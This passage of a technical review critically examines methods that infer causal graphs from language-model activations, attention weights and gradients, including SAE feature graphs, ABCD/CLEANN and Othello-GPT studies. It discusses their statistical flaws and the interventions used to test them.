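The arrows also can't be direct effects within a forward pass, because features in the same layer do not affect each other, even across tokens. When a model generates text, earlier features could influence later ones, since each word it produces becomes part of its input. But Song and colleagues ran the model on existing documents, so this could not happen.

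### Synthetic data

In the first test, three features followed known matrices B and M, and a random matrix mixed them into observations. After about 51 million samples, the estimated matrices closely matched the true ones.

The second test had between 128 and 1,024 features and 50 million samples. Song and colleagues matched each recovered feature with a true one and found an average correlation of about 0.9. Two earlier methods had trouble with large numbers of dimensions. IDOL ran out of memory above 200, and iCITRIS failed above 16. Both have to compute large matrices of derivatives, whereas in a linear model the derivatives are the coefficients.

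Song and colleagues conclude that their method recovers true relationships with up to a thousand hidden dimensions. However, the correlation measures only the features. With 1,024 features, the true matrix B had roughly 105,000 arrows, and they don't report how many of these the method found.

A correlation of 0.9 is also too low to guarantee the right arrows. In the chain A → B → C from the first section, suppose the recovered B has a correlation of 0.9 with the true B and the error is independent noise. The partial correlation of A and C given the recovered B is then 0.09 instead of 0. A dependence of that size is easy to detect with millions of rows, so a method without a strong sparsity penalty would add a false arrow from A to C.

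### Expected relations in Pythia-160M

For the test on a real model, Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The main run had 3,072 features and lags of up to 20 tokens. For each pair of features, they kept the largest coefficient across all lags.

They then checked whether the method found known relations in the text. In legal documents, they chose sequences that start with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". In XML files, an encoding label comes before tags such as "!DOCTYPE", and in emails, the dashes that mark a forwarded message come before words such as "Subject" or "Thanks". For each type of text, they picked the two features that fired on the two parts of the pattern but not in contrasting text. The recovery score is the coefficient between these two features, divided by the standard deviation of all the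 coefficients in B.

| Text | Song and colleagues' method | Regression on ordinary SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives nonzero coefficients higher scores when fewer of them are nonzero. If one coefficient in 400 has the same nonzero value and the rest are zero, the standard deviation is about a twentieth of that value, so every nonzero coefficient scores about 20, whether or not it is correct. Song and colleagues' method penalises nonzero coefficients, but the regression they describe does not. It would have been fairer to give both methods the same penalty, or to report how the expected pair ranks among all 9.4 million. Even ignoring the effect of sparsity, the email score is not high. If the coefficients were normally distributed, about 37,000 of them would score above 2.66.

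The appendix gives scores of 20.02 and 2.39 for what seems to be the legal comparison, but does not explain why the second figure differs from 0.54.

### "Appeals" and "affirmed"

The legal score comes from an arrow that runs from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed". Song and colleagues interpret the arrow as the model capturing the procedural flow of legal judgments. A higher court that agrees with a lower one affirms its decision, so the features follow an order that exists in the documents and that a table of word counts would show without any model.

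A lagged regression may draw an arrow between two features even if they fire in no particular order. Suppose a tenth of all tokens are in legal documents, and the "appeals" and "affirmed" features each fire on 5% of the tokens there, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Across all documents, the "affirmed" feature is about ten times as likely to fire at a given distance after an "appeals" token as after any other token, because both features indicate a legal document. A lagged regression that leaves out document type would draw an arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed". The coefficient in the reverse direction would be just as large in this example, so comparing the two would show whether word order contributes anything.

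Song and colleagues mention that strongly related features tend to fire under very similar prompts and that the clearest relations follow explicit syntax, which both fit this explanation. When they extended the lags to 100 tokens, they found relations such as "monument" to "from" and "seek" to "opportunity", which look like ordinary word combinations. The arrows in B resemble Granger causality, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) says reflects "predictive rather than structural causation".

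*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that such dependence can owe much to the text. It compared natural documents with sequences that joined sentences from different documents, using Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After an SAE feature fired, the signal along its direction faded more slowly in the natural documents. Earlier feature activations helped reconstruct later activation vectors only if they came from natural documents. Mixing the sentences disrupts both the text and whatever context the model carries forward, so this control can't separate their effects.

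A direct test would be to replace "appeals" with another word, keep the rest of the document, and check whether the later feature changes. It may not, because "affirmed" is still in the input and could activate its feature on its own.

In the paper's section on steering, Song and colleagues took pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "walk" and "walked", and checked whether the differences between their features were consistent. They did not change any activations, although steering usually means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to them. The average correlation within each category was above 0.86. This supports the claim that the model's features capture concepts, but it does not test any arrow in the learned graph.

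The labels are less consistent. People assigned them by reading the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly. Feature 2592 is labelled as geographical locations in one example, and as "research", "magazine" and "module" in others. The main list has an arrow with coefficient 0.74 from feature 1657, labelled as official vocabulary, to feature 1124, labelled as adjectives in formal usage. The appendix, which reportedly uses the same settings, has an arrow the other way, with feature 1124 labelled as a text-encoding marker and feature 1657 as tags. Both arrows could exist, since a lagged graph allows effects in both directions. But it is unclear how to interpret an arrow between features that each have several meanings.

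### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) looked for features of GPT-2 Medium that interact during multi-step reasoning. They learned a separate graph for each of three question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (questions that require unstated intermediate steps) and LogiQA (logic problems).

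1. Run the model on 300 examples, record the residual stream at layer 12 of 24, and average it over the tokens.
2. Train an SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 fire on each example.
3. Take the 64 features that fire most often and fit a matrix W that predicts each one linearly from the others, with a penalty on nonzero weights and another on cycles.

The graphs had 226 edges for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA, about 6% of the possible edges. All the features come from one layer, so the correct causal graph would have no edges.

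Meherab and colleagues describe the penalty on cycles as DAGMA's, but the formula they print, tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64, is the one from NOTEARS. The penalty ended between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which they treat as zero, but a graph with that penalty could still contain cycles. Two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 add only 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005, to the penalty, and the evaluation counts every weight above 0.01 as an edge.

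### An intervention in the fitted equations

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues define a Causal Fidelity Score. They describe the evaluation as intervention-style, and its central quantity is the effect of setting a feature i to zero. Let C be the table of feature values, with one row per example. The fitted model predicts feature j as column j of CW, which is the sum of every feature's column multiplied by its weight on j. Setting feature i to zero removes one term from that sum, namely C_i × W_ij. The effect is the total absolute change in the prediction, averaged over the features that i points to:

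effect of i = (sum of i's values over all examples) × (mean weight of i's outgoing edges)

Suppose a feature's values add up to 150 and its two outgoing edges have weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The effect is the sum multiplied by the mean weight, 150 × 0.3 = 45. The evaluation never reruns GPT-2, so this result doesn't depend on what the model would do without that feature. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a discussion of how to study unfamiliar structures in language models, states the usual requirement that an intervention must modify the model's internal state.

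The score takes the 20 features with the most outgoing edges, divides each one's effect by that of a randomly chosen feature, and averages the ratios. The formula sets a minimum of 0.001 for the random feature's effect and caps each ratio at 10. Over the three datasets and five random seeds, the average was 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both features were random.

Meherab and colleagues say that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing edges. Such a feature has an effect of zero, which the formula raises to 0.001. The feature with an effect of 45 then has a ratio of 45,000, which the cap reduces to 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing edges and the remaining ratios averaged 1.3, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues regard the reported score as a lower bound because of the cap, but they also suggest drawing random features only from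 those with outgoing edges, which could lower the score considerably.

The paper reports a random baseline of 1.032 for all three datasets, with the same standard deviation each time, and describes this value as close to 1 by construction. That is hard to reconcile with the formula. If just one feature in ten had no outgoing edges, 9% of the pairs of random features would reach the cap, and the baseline would average at least 1.7.

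In another comparison, a random graph scored close to 1. Any graph with evenly spread edges would score about the same under this formula, because only about one feature in 40 would lack outgoing edges. So the result shows that the learned graphs' edges are unevenly spread, which is a property of the fitted matrix.

Meherab and colleagues also used the same 300 examples to fit and to evaluate each graph. The differences from the baselines were highly significant over 15 runs, but this shows only that the procedure gives similar scores when repeated on these datasets. LogiQA had the highest score, 5.77, but its prompts have almost no words in the paper's chart of prompt lengths because the dataset keeps the context in a separate field. Meherab and colleagues do not say whether the model received that context.

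The paper acknowledges that the fitted equations are linear, that the features come from one layer of one model, and that a software error invalidated one of the measurements. The baseline named after ROME, a method that locates facts by patching, ranks features by variance without patching. Meherab and colleagues advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence and name over-interpretation as the main risk.

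*CausalGaze* (2026) also applies interventions to a graph built from a model, with hidden states as nodes and attention as edges. The graph only has to help a classifier detect false answers, so it can be useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism correctly.

### The background, condition and ending of stories

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses differences between datasets instead of the order of tokens. Its algorithm, CREATOR, assumes that all the datasets share one causal graph and one linear mixing of the hidden variables, while the strengths of the effects vary. It needs at least as many datasets as hidden variables, and at most one noise term may be Gaussian.

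CREATOR first searches for a combination of the observed values that, in every dataset, is independent of the residuals when the observed values are regressed on it. With non-Gaussian noise, only a variable without causes passes this test. The algorithm removes that variable's influence and repeats the search, which gives a causal order. It then deletes arrows whose coefficients do not vary between datasets as a real effect's would. Finally, it separates the variables as far as the theory allows. In simulations with two to seven hidden variables, it recovered both the variables and the graphs better than an earlier algorithm, LiNGCReL.

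For the case study, GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote 900 stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. Every story had a background, a condition and an ending. Chen, Liu and Wang ran the stories through six other language models, recorded the models' last hidden states and reduced them to 30 dimensions by random projection. They assumed "by common sense" that the true graph was background → condition, condition → ending and background → ending.

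Across the six models, CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows and LiNGCReL found 8. CREATOR got all three arrows right for three of the models. One weakness of the test is that the expected graph contains every arrow its order allows, so the only possible errors are missing or reversed arrows. An algorithm that always drew all three arrows would score 18 if it put the labels in the right order. If it put them in random order, it would score 9 on average and get all three arrows right for one model in six. Its chance of getting all three right for at least three models would be about 6% if the models were independent, but they aren't, because they were all given the same stories.

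The algorithm returns variables without names, so Chen, Liu and Wang trained a small neural network to label one as the background and another as the condition, and they called the remaining one the ending. In a graph with all three arrows, their theorem identifies the condition only up to a mixture with the background, and the ending only up to a mixture of all three.

The expected graph is also a claim about stories and is the same for all six models. Any difference between their results therefore counts as an error of the algorithm and cannot be evidence that two models process stories differently. Chen, Liu and Wang call the study a proof of concept that needs a broader evaluation. They suggest checking whether changes to the recovered variables have the intended effects on the data.

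### Regression from earlier layers to later ones

Graphs between layers avoid the problem of features that cannot affect each other. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. It uses the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The arrows follow the layer order, so the graph has no cycles. CircuitLasso runs the model once per input and then needs only the recorded activations.

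Yin and colleagues make weaker claims than the studies above. They treat the residual as the error of a linear approximation because activations are deterministic. They do not rely on identifiability theorems, and they note that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold only approximately in a transformer.

They also tested CircuitLasso against known circuits, using the name-completion task described earlier and 16 synthetic cases from InterpBench, a set of small transformers. Its graphs were about as close to the true ones, by structural Hamming distance, as those from two methods that approximate patching, and it took much less time. This is encouraging evidence that observational data can be enough when the variables are in different layers and their order is known. However, the comparison covered only components of the model. SAE features have no comparable set of known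 graphs, and the evidence for them is a set of readable examples and a practical test on new types of text.

CircuitLasso could still draw false arrows between SAE features for two reasons. First, it fits each pair of layers separately, so an indirect effect can look like a direct one. In the chain A → B → C, regressing C on A alone gives a coefficient of 0.4, even though A affects C only through B. Second, Yin and colleagues call their graph a conservative map of the strongest dependencies because the penalty removes weak ones, but a hidden common cause can create a strong one, as with the false arrow from layer 3 to layer 9 in the previous section.

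### What fit, stability and readable labels can establish

A good fit shows that a graph summarises associations in the recorded data. It can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same associations, and some measures of fit don't involve the arrows at all. Song and colleagues' reconstruction loss is one of these. Their decoder rebuilds the activations from the features alone, so B and M can be badly wrong without raising the loss. It stayed between 0.0126 and 0.0128 when they varied the weight of their sparsity penalty from 0 to 0.1. Their other measure, called independence loss, does use the arrows, but it is the average absolute size of the noise terms, so two identical noise terms would score the same as two independent ones of the same size.

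When there are few rows, a graph can also fit the training data largely by chance. With 300 rows, an ordinary regression of one variable on 63 unrelated ones explains about 21% of that variable's variance on average. A sparsity penalty reduces this chance fit, and evaluating the graph on new prompts would show how much remains.

Stability across seeds or samples makes an edge less likely to be an accident of one run, but it doesn't protect against systematic error. In the earlier example, two features of the same layer had a hidden common cause and a correlation of 0.32. With 300 prompts, a test at the 5% level would detect that correlation in more than 999 samples out of 1,000, so the false edge would return almost every time. Meherab and colleagues call their graphs stable across seeds, but their evidence is a small spread in the Causal Fidelity Score. Two runs could have the same score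 and share few edges.

Readable labels help researchers decide what to test. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict when a feature fires without confirming that the feature has any causal role. They cite a finding that automatic interpretability scores can be high even on random structure. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports experiments on formal languages in which SAE features correlated with readable properties of the input but had limited influence on the computation. An arrow between two well-labelled features, such as "appeals" and "affirmed", can also seem convincing because it matches what people know about the world, but an arrow that came from the text would be expected to match too.

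Better scores of the same kind would not remove this limit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that two response functions can produce identical observational data but differ in how the output changes after an edit. The two compiled transformers, one reading z and the other reading its copy, are an example. Telling such functions apart requires an assumption about the model or an experiment on it.

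Some controls that take little compute could remove weak candidate edges before anyone runs an experiment. A researcher could learn one graph from the words alone and another from the activations of a copy of the model with random weights, run on the same documents. An edge that also appears in the second graph can arise without anything the model learned in training.

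## Graphs over the tokens of one input, read from attention

Each graph in the previous section summarised many texts. Researchers at Intel Labs instead draw a graph for a single text, with its tokens as the variables. One text gives only one row of data, which is too little to estimate correlations, so they derive the correlations from the transformer's attention weights.

### From attention weights to a graph

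*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) introduced the method, called ABCD (attention-based causal discovery). An attention head computes its output as Z = AV. Row j of V is the value vector of token j, the information the head can copy from that position. Entry (i, j) of the attention matrix A is the weight of token j's value vector in the output at position i.

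The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose that the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance matrix of the outputs is then AAᵀ.
2. A linear causal model with Gaussian noise has the form X = GX + U, where G contains the weights of the arrows and U the noise. Solving for X gives X = (I − G)⁻¹U. Entry (i, j) of (I − G)⁻¹ is the total effect of variable j on variable i, added up over all directed paths.
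3. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of X is (I − G)⁻¹ times its own transpose. This has the same form as AAᵀ, so the method treats attention weights as total effects and value vectors as noise.
4. Convert AAᵀ to correlations, test partial correlations with Fisher's z, and give the results to a constraint-based algorithm. Rohekar and colleagues use ICD (iterative causal discovery), which allows for hidden common causes and returns a PAG, as FCI does.

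Here is a small example with three tokens, in a model where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Dividing each row by its diagonal entry leaves the correlations unchanged and gives, up to rounding, total effects of 0.8 for token 1 on token 2, 0.5 for token 2 on token 3, and 0.4 for token 1 on token 3. These are the total effects in the chain A → B → C from the first section, so the algorithm removes the edge between tokens 1 and 3, even though a fifth of position 3's attention goes to token 1.

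In the layer itself, token 1 contributes directly to output 3, which contains 0.21 times that token's value vector. None of this contribution passes through position 2. Overwriting the value vector while holding the other two fixed would change output 3, so the missing edge can't describe how the layer computes its output.

### What the derivation assumes

The first step assumes that different tokens' value vectors are uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues justify this by the central limit theorem and the independence of the columns of the weight matrix that produces V. But the central limit theorem is about sums becoming normally distributed, and does not make different tokens uncorrelated. Value vectors in the last layer are likely to be correlated, because earlier layers have moved information between positions. If each of two tokens attends only to itself and their value vectors have a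 correlation of 0.9, their outputs also have a correlation of 0.9, but AAᵀ gives a correlation of zero. A researcher could estimate the correlations from V, which the same forward pass produces.

The method uses the last attention layer because no later step moves information between tokens. It treats earlier layers as supplying context and draws a separate graph for each head.

The main theorem states that the equivalence class the algorithm finds contains the true graph of the process that produced a text. It assumes the Markov and faithfulness conditions, that a causal model generated each training sequence, and that each output vector identifies its input token. According to the proof, tokens and output vectors share a causal graph because they correspond one to one. However, output vectors can also identify their input tokens when each position in the last layer attends almost entirely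 to itself. The graph read from that attention would be almost empty, whatever process produced the text.

The opposite case, where a head spreads its attention equally over its own position and all earlier ones, is also a problem. After the division by the diagonal, every total effect is 1, as in a chain where each token is the only direct cause of the next. With perfect tests, the algorithm would return this chain for every text, although the head's weights do not depend on the text.

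Attention weights also can't represent every causal model. They are positive, so every total effect is positive and no two tokens are ever exactly independent. The first round can therefore remove an edge only when a correlation is below the cut-off. That cut-off depends on the number of independent rows in a sample, but an attention matrix is not a sample and has no such number. Neither this paper nor its sequel gives the number the researchers used.

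### CLEANN: explaining one prediction

Rohekar and colleagues use the graph in an explanation tool called CLEANN (causal explanations from attention in neural networks), which looks for a small set of tokens whose removal changes the model's prediction.

1. Add the prediction to the input as if it were an observed token, run the model, and learn a PAG from the last layer's attention.
2. List sets of tokens that may influence the prediction according to the graph, starting with the smallest. A set can include a token that has no edge to the prediction if conditioning on the tokens between them makes the two dependent, as with the fuel and the battery in the car example.
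3. Delete each set in turn and rerun the model. Stop when the prediction changes.

The first test used BERT, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the average number of tokens per explanation across 25,000 reviews of each length. Both baselines choose tokens by their raw attention weights, and the second adds a token only if doing so brings the prediction closer to changing.

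| Review length in tokens | Pure attention | Smart attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

In one negative review, CLEANN selected "bad" and "but", while the baselines selected "bad" together with "pizza" or "cinema".

In the second test, CLEANN explained film recommendations by BERT4Rec, a similar transformer. Its sets were smaller than those of pure attention in about 25% of sessions and larger in about 10%. With CLEANN, the model's new first choice after the deletion also tended to rank higher among its original top five, which suggests that the deleted films mattered mainly for the original recommendation.

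CLEANN reruns the model before accepting a set, which makes these explanations reliable in one respect. But that check would work equally well for sets from any source, so it doesn't confirm the graph. CLEANN also tries small sets first, whereas the baselines build one set step by step, so part of its advantage may come from the search. Running the same search on random graphs would show how much the learned graph contributes.

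### Othello and chess

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to two GPT models that other researchers had trained on records of about 132,000 real Othello games and 2.9 million real chess games. Each model learned only to predict the next move and received no information about the board or the rules. GPT models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the algorithm adds tokens one at a time and never treats a later token as a cause of an earlier one. This is correct for board games, since a move can't affect the moves before it.

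The rules determine which moves make others possible. In one Othello opening, Black's first move turns a disc that Black's second move needs, and White's second move depends on the first moves of both players. The learned graph has exactly these arrows. The paper also shows a chess opening where the graph looks right, but it does not compare graphs with the rules across its test games, which would have measured accuracy directly.

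Instead, the researchers scored how confidently the algorithm could infer a graph. They divided the p-values from the independence tests at 0.01. P-values above the threshold count as independences and should be spread out, because p-values are uniformly distributed when two variables really are independent. P-values below it should cluster near zero. The score is the difference between the entropies (a measure of spread) of the two groups:

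R = H_ind − H_dep

This reasoning suits p-values from random samples better than p-values from a single attention matrix. If a matrix fits a sparse graph exactly, as in the three-token example, the partial correlations for missing edges are zero and their p-values are all 1. Identical p-values have the lowest possible entropy, so a perfect fit can lower the score.

The test games consisted of random legal moves, unlike the training games, in which people were trying to win. The Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. In both games, legal moves were more common when R was higher. For Othello, the researchers also compared games of equal length:

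- With correlations taken straight from pairs of tokens, R was significantly higher before legal moves than before illegal ones at only one of six lengths.
- With all the conditional tests that the algorithm needed, the difference was significant at four of the six lengths and positive at all of them.

The conditional tests appear to add information about whether the model will follow the rules. But R measures confidence rather than accuracy, so a head could score highly with a wrong graph. The association could also arise if games that resemble the training data produce both more orderly attention and more legal moves.

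In a further experiment, the researchers intervened on the model by removing heads from the last layer, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores. The models made more legal moves after losing low-scoring heads than after losing high-scoring ones, so the high-scoring heads matter more for following the rules. This is evidence about whole heads, not about any arrow in the graphs. Comparing R with a simpler score, such as how concentrated a head's attention is, would show whether the causal analysis is needed to find the heads that matter more.

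### Reading a graph from predictions

Another approach ignores attention and asks how much each earlier value matters to the model's prediction. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* does this for time series. It trains a transformer to predict the next values of several variables from their past, and then computes derivatives of the output. The theorem behind it says that variable j, ℓ steps earlier, is a direct cause of variable i exactly when

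E[(∂ log p(X_(i,t) | past) / ∂X_(j,t−ℓ))²] > 0

If this quantity is zero, the earlier value adds no information about X_i once the rest of the past is known. Assuming faithfulness, there is no arrow from it to X_i, as in the test recommended in the theory section for variables in a known order. The theorem assumes a smooth probability density, no effects within a time step, and no hidden variable that makes a non-cause informative.

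The experiments used between 50,000 and a million samples from simulated systems of 10 to 50 variables, each with about three direct causes. Older methods needed less data on simple linear systems, but the transformer usually did better with nonlinear or long-delayed effects. The transformer added false arrows when there were hidden variables. Passing the graph to an algorithm that allows for hidden variables could reduce these errors.

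The theorem is not specific to transformers, and a convolutional network did about as well in many of the simulations. On three realistic datasets, a small transformer and a plain two-layer network, read in the same way, had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91 for air quality, 0.70 and 0.63 for traffic, and 0.72 and 0.87 for medical data.

*seq2cause* (Math, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of discrete events, such as vehicle fault codes. The method tests whether an event changes a trained model's probabilities for what follows, given the earlier events. Math proves that the error in the graph shrinks as these probabilities get closer to the true ones, and concludes that every leading next-token model is already "a causal discovery engine". *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the method beat the best alternative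 by more than 20 points of F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

The conclusion does not follow for ordinary text, because Math's proof assumes causal sufficiency. In the earlier example, "appeals" made "affirmed" more likely because both words indicate a legal document. A better language model would use that clue more accurately, so the false arrow would remain.

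A graph can also be hard to extract from a model that predicts well. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm an earlier result of their own. They had trained a Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) to predict time series, and multiplying its output and input weights seemed to recover the causal graph. But a linear model did as well or better on all six synthetic datasets. On a standard simulated weather system with a known graph, the Mamba readout had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.99 for PCMCI, a PC-based method for time series. About 60% of an apparent benefit from interventional data came from having more data. The study did not test gradients or attention, so its results count only against reading graphs from weights in this way.

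### A causal model decoded from the residual stream

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, started from known causal models and looked for them inside a transformer. Each causal model had four variables and ten weights, each −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. A 12-layer transformer learned to predict text about them in an artificial language. Some strings contained a causal model's four-letter code and noisy values after interventions. Others contained answers to counterfactual questions, such as what V4 would have been if V3 had been 0.9.

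For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer was trained on data but no counterfactual answers. It still answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue in the NeurIPS version that the transformer must have combined the structures it had discovered with a general method for answering counterfactuals. The training text described interventions, so the transformer did not discover the structures from observation alone.

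They then trained linear decoders to read each weight from the residual stream at the end of the four-letter code. By layer 7, the decoders identified one constant term almost perfectly and the other nine weights 45% to 77% of the time on models they had not been trained on. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the residual stream until the decoder read the weight from V1 to V2 as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers about all four variables then matched the correct answers for the model with the new weight. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, but it is a single example, and the edit was in layer 3, where the decoder for that weight was right only 40% of the time. Results for many edits would be more convincing.

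### Three things a graph could describe

The sentence "The alarm went off because there was a fire" describes a fire causing an alarm. A GPT model processing the sentence can carry information only from "alarm" to "fire", because "alarm" comes first. The model may also represent the fact that fires set off alarms. The arrows in a causal graph can therefore differ depending on whether it describes the process behind the text, the model's computation or the model's representation. *CausalNTP* (2026) points out that a next-token predictor can use effects as well as causes when both appear earlier in the text.

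| Study | Graph read from | What the graph describes | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohekar and colleagues | Attention in the last layer | Intended as the process behind one input | Deleting tokens or heads; legal moves |
| *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* | Gradients of predictions | The process behind a time series | Known simulated graphs |
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Residual stream, with trained decoders | The network's representation of a known model | Editing the representation |

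The time-series study also changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the effects on the predictions correlated strongly with its gradient scores. This supports also reading its graph as a description of which inputs the trained model depends on. If the model has learned a dependence that isn't a causal link in the process that generated the data, the graph can describe the model accurately and still contain a false arrow.

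Token order matters most for ABCD. In Othello, moves appear in their causal order. In the sentence about the alarm, the GPT version of the method uses token order to rule out an arrow from "fire" to "alarm" before it runs any test.

### Do attention weights carry causal information?

In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation of a model's output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on the task. Rohekar and colleagues agree with Jain and Wallace that a high weight need not mean influence, because raw weights reflect only pairwise dependence, but they hold that conditional independence tests can extract the causal structure.

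Some recent evidence supports a causal reading of attention. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examined the attention weights from the target variable's position to the other variables in a foundation model for tables. In layers 10 and 11, these weights separated direct causes from other variables with an AUROC of up to 0.99. By layer 8, indirect causes received no more attention than variables with no influence on the target. The weights reflected the size of a direct effect but not its sign.

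This result conflicts with the derivation of ABCD, which treats attention weights as total effects. If they were, indirect causes should receive attention too, but in the table model attention was negatively correlated with total effects in every layer. Running ABCD on weights that already identify direct causes would misinterpret them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) adds theoretical support in simple cases by analysing a single attention layer whose trained scores can represent the graph behind the data.

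The main argument against reading graphs from attention is that it may work poorly in deeper transformers. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, attention gave fairly accurate graphs in one-layer transformers but revealed little of the graph in four-layer ones, where gradients still worked. After several layers, the vector at a position contains information from many other positions, so attention to that position is no longer attention to one token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) avoids some of this mixing by studying a simplified transformer whose layers append their outputs to the residual stream instead of adding them. ABCD reads the last layer, where the tokens in an ordinary transformer have had the most layers in which to mix.

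Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the table model's attention was most informative in its late layers. The two studies used different data and architectures, and neither examined a language model reading ordinary text. A more direct test on such a model would be to block attention from one position to another, as researchers do when they patch heads, and compare the change in output with the edges ABCD keeps.

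## Activation graphs tested by intervening on the model

Some researchers have used correlations to find groups of activations, then changed those activations in the running model. This work includes the strongest results so far for graphs learned from observation.

### Features that fire together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for the SAE features that Gemma 2 2B uses to answer simple questions. Each question combines a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as capital city. They built a separate graph for each prompt:

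1. Run the model on a prompt with three solved examples. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
2. Draw an arrow from a feature to one in the next layer if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Remove generic features, meaning those that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large text collection.
4. Split the rest into connected components, which are groups of features joined by edges, whichever way the arrows point.

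They then ablated each component and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Two or three components typically had a much larger effect than the others.

Next they tried to steer the model's answers. For example, they ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component while asking for the capital of China. The attempt succeeded if the model answered "Abuja". They also tried replacing the relation, and replacing the country and the relation together.

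| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Forms of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%. Damaging a model at random would not make it give the right answer to a different question, so the components must carry information about particular concepts and relations. The study is good evidence that correlations can lead researchers to features that affect a model's output.

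The method worked less well for verbs. Replacing the relation never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense, and the 23% came entirely from capitalisation and first letters. Steering between translation languages succeeded only 27% of the time with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

Some of the success is due to choices that the researchers made after seeing the effects of interventions. They selected the components by hand, and for country facts they checked how ablating each one changed the answers. For translation and verbs, they merged several components to represent one concept or relation. They also tried about 20 steering strengths and reported the one with the highest success rate. For country concepts, the rate was 96% at a strength of 0.10, 87% at 0.05 and 54% at 0.20.

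### What steering leaves untested

Deng and colleagues intervened on whole components and on single features, but they did not test any individual edge. The last step of their method does not use the direction of the edges, so reversing every edge would give the same components and success rates.

A correlation of 0.9 within one prompt is also weak evidence for an edge. The prompts for capital cities have about 30 tokens. Suppose that feature F in layer 5 and feature G in layer 6 both fire only on the word "China", with values of 6 and 2. Their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, as it would be for any other positive values. Every pair of features in adjacent layers that fire only on this word therefore gets an arrow, whether or not one affects the other.

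Many of the edges probably join a feature to a near-copy of itself in the next layer's residual stream. These edges are useful for grouping features but reveal little about how the model computes anything. Testing an edge from feature F to feature G would require changing F and measuring G, but Deng and colleagues measured the model's output instead of G.

The study tested whether a group of features works better than a single one. Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts, so the components added 10 to 15 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of this gain depends on the graph, because the study didn't compare the components with an equal number of influential features chosen without using edges, or with random features.

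### Groups of attention heads

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) used random controls to examine whether heads that become focused on the same inputs form a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out a function.

For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position and marked it as above or below that head's median. Xu then used logistic regression to predict each head's mark from the marks of all the others. A large coefficient indicates that two heads are dependent given the rest, so the result is like a causal graph without arrowheads. Xu clustered the heads by these coefficients, ablated one cluster, and compared the damage with that caused by ablating each of five random groups of the same size.

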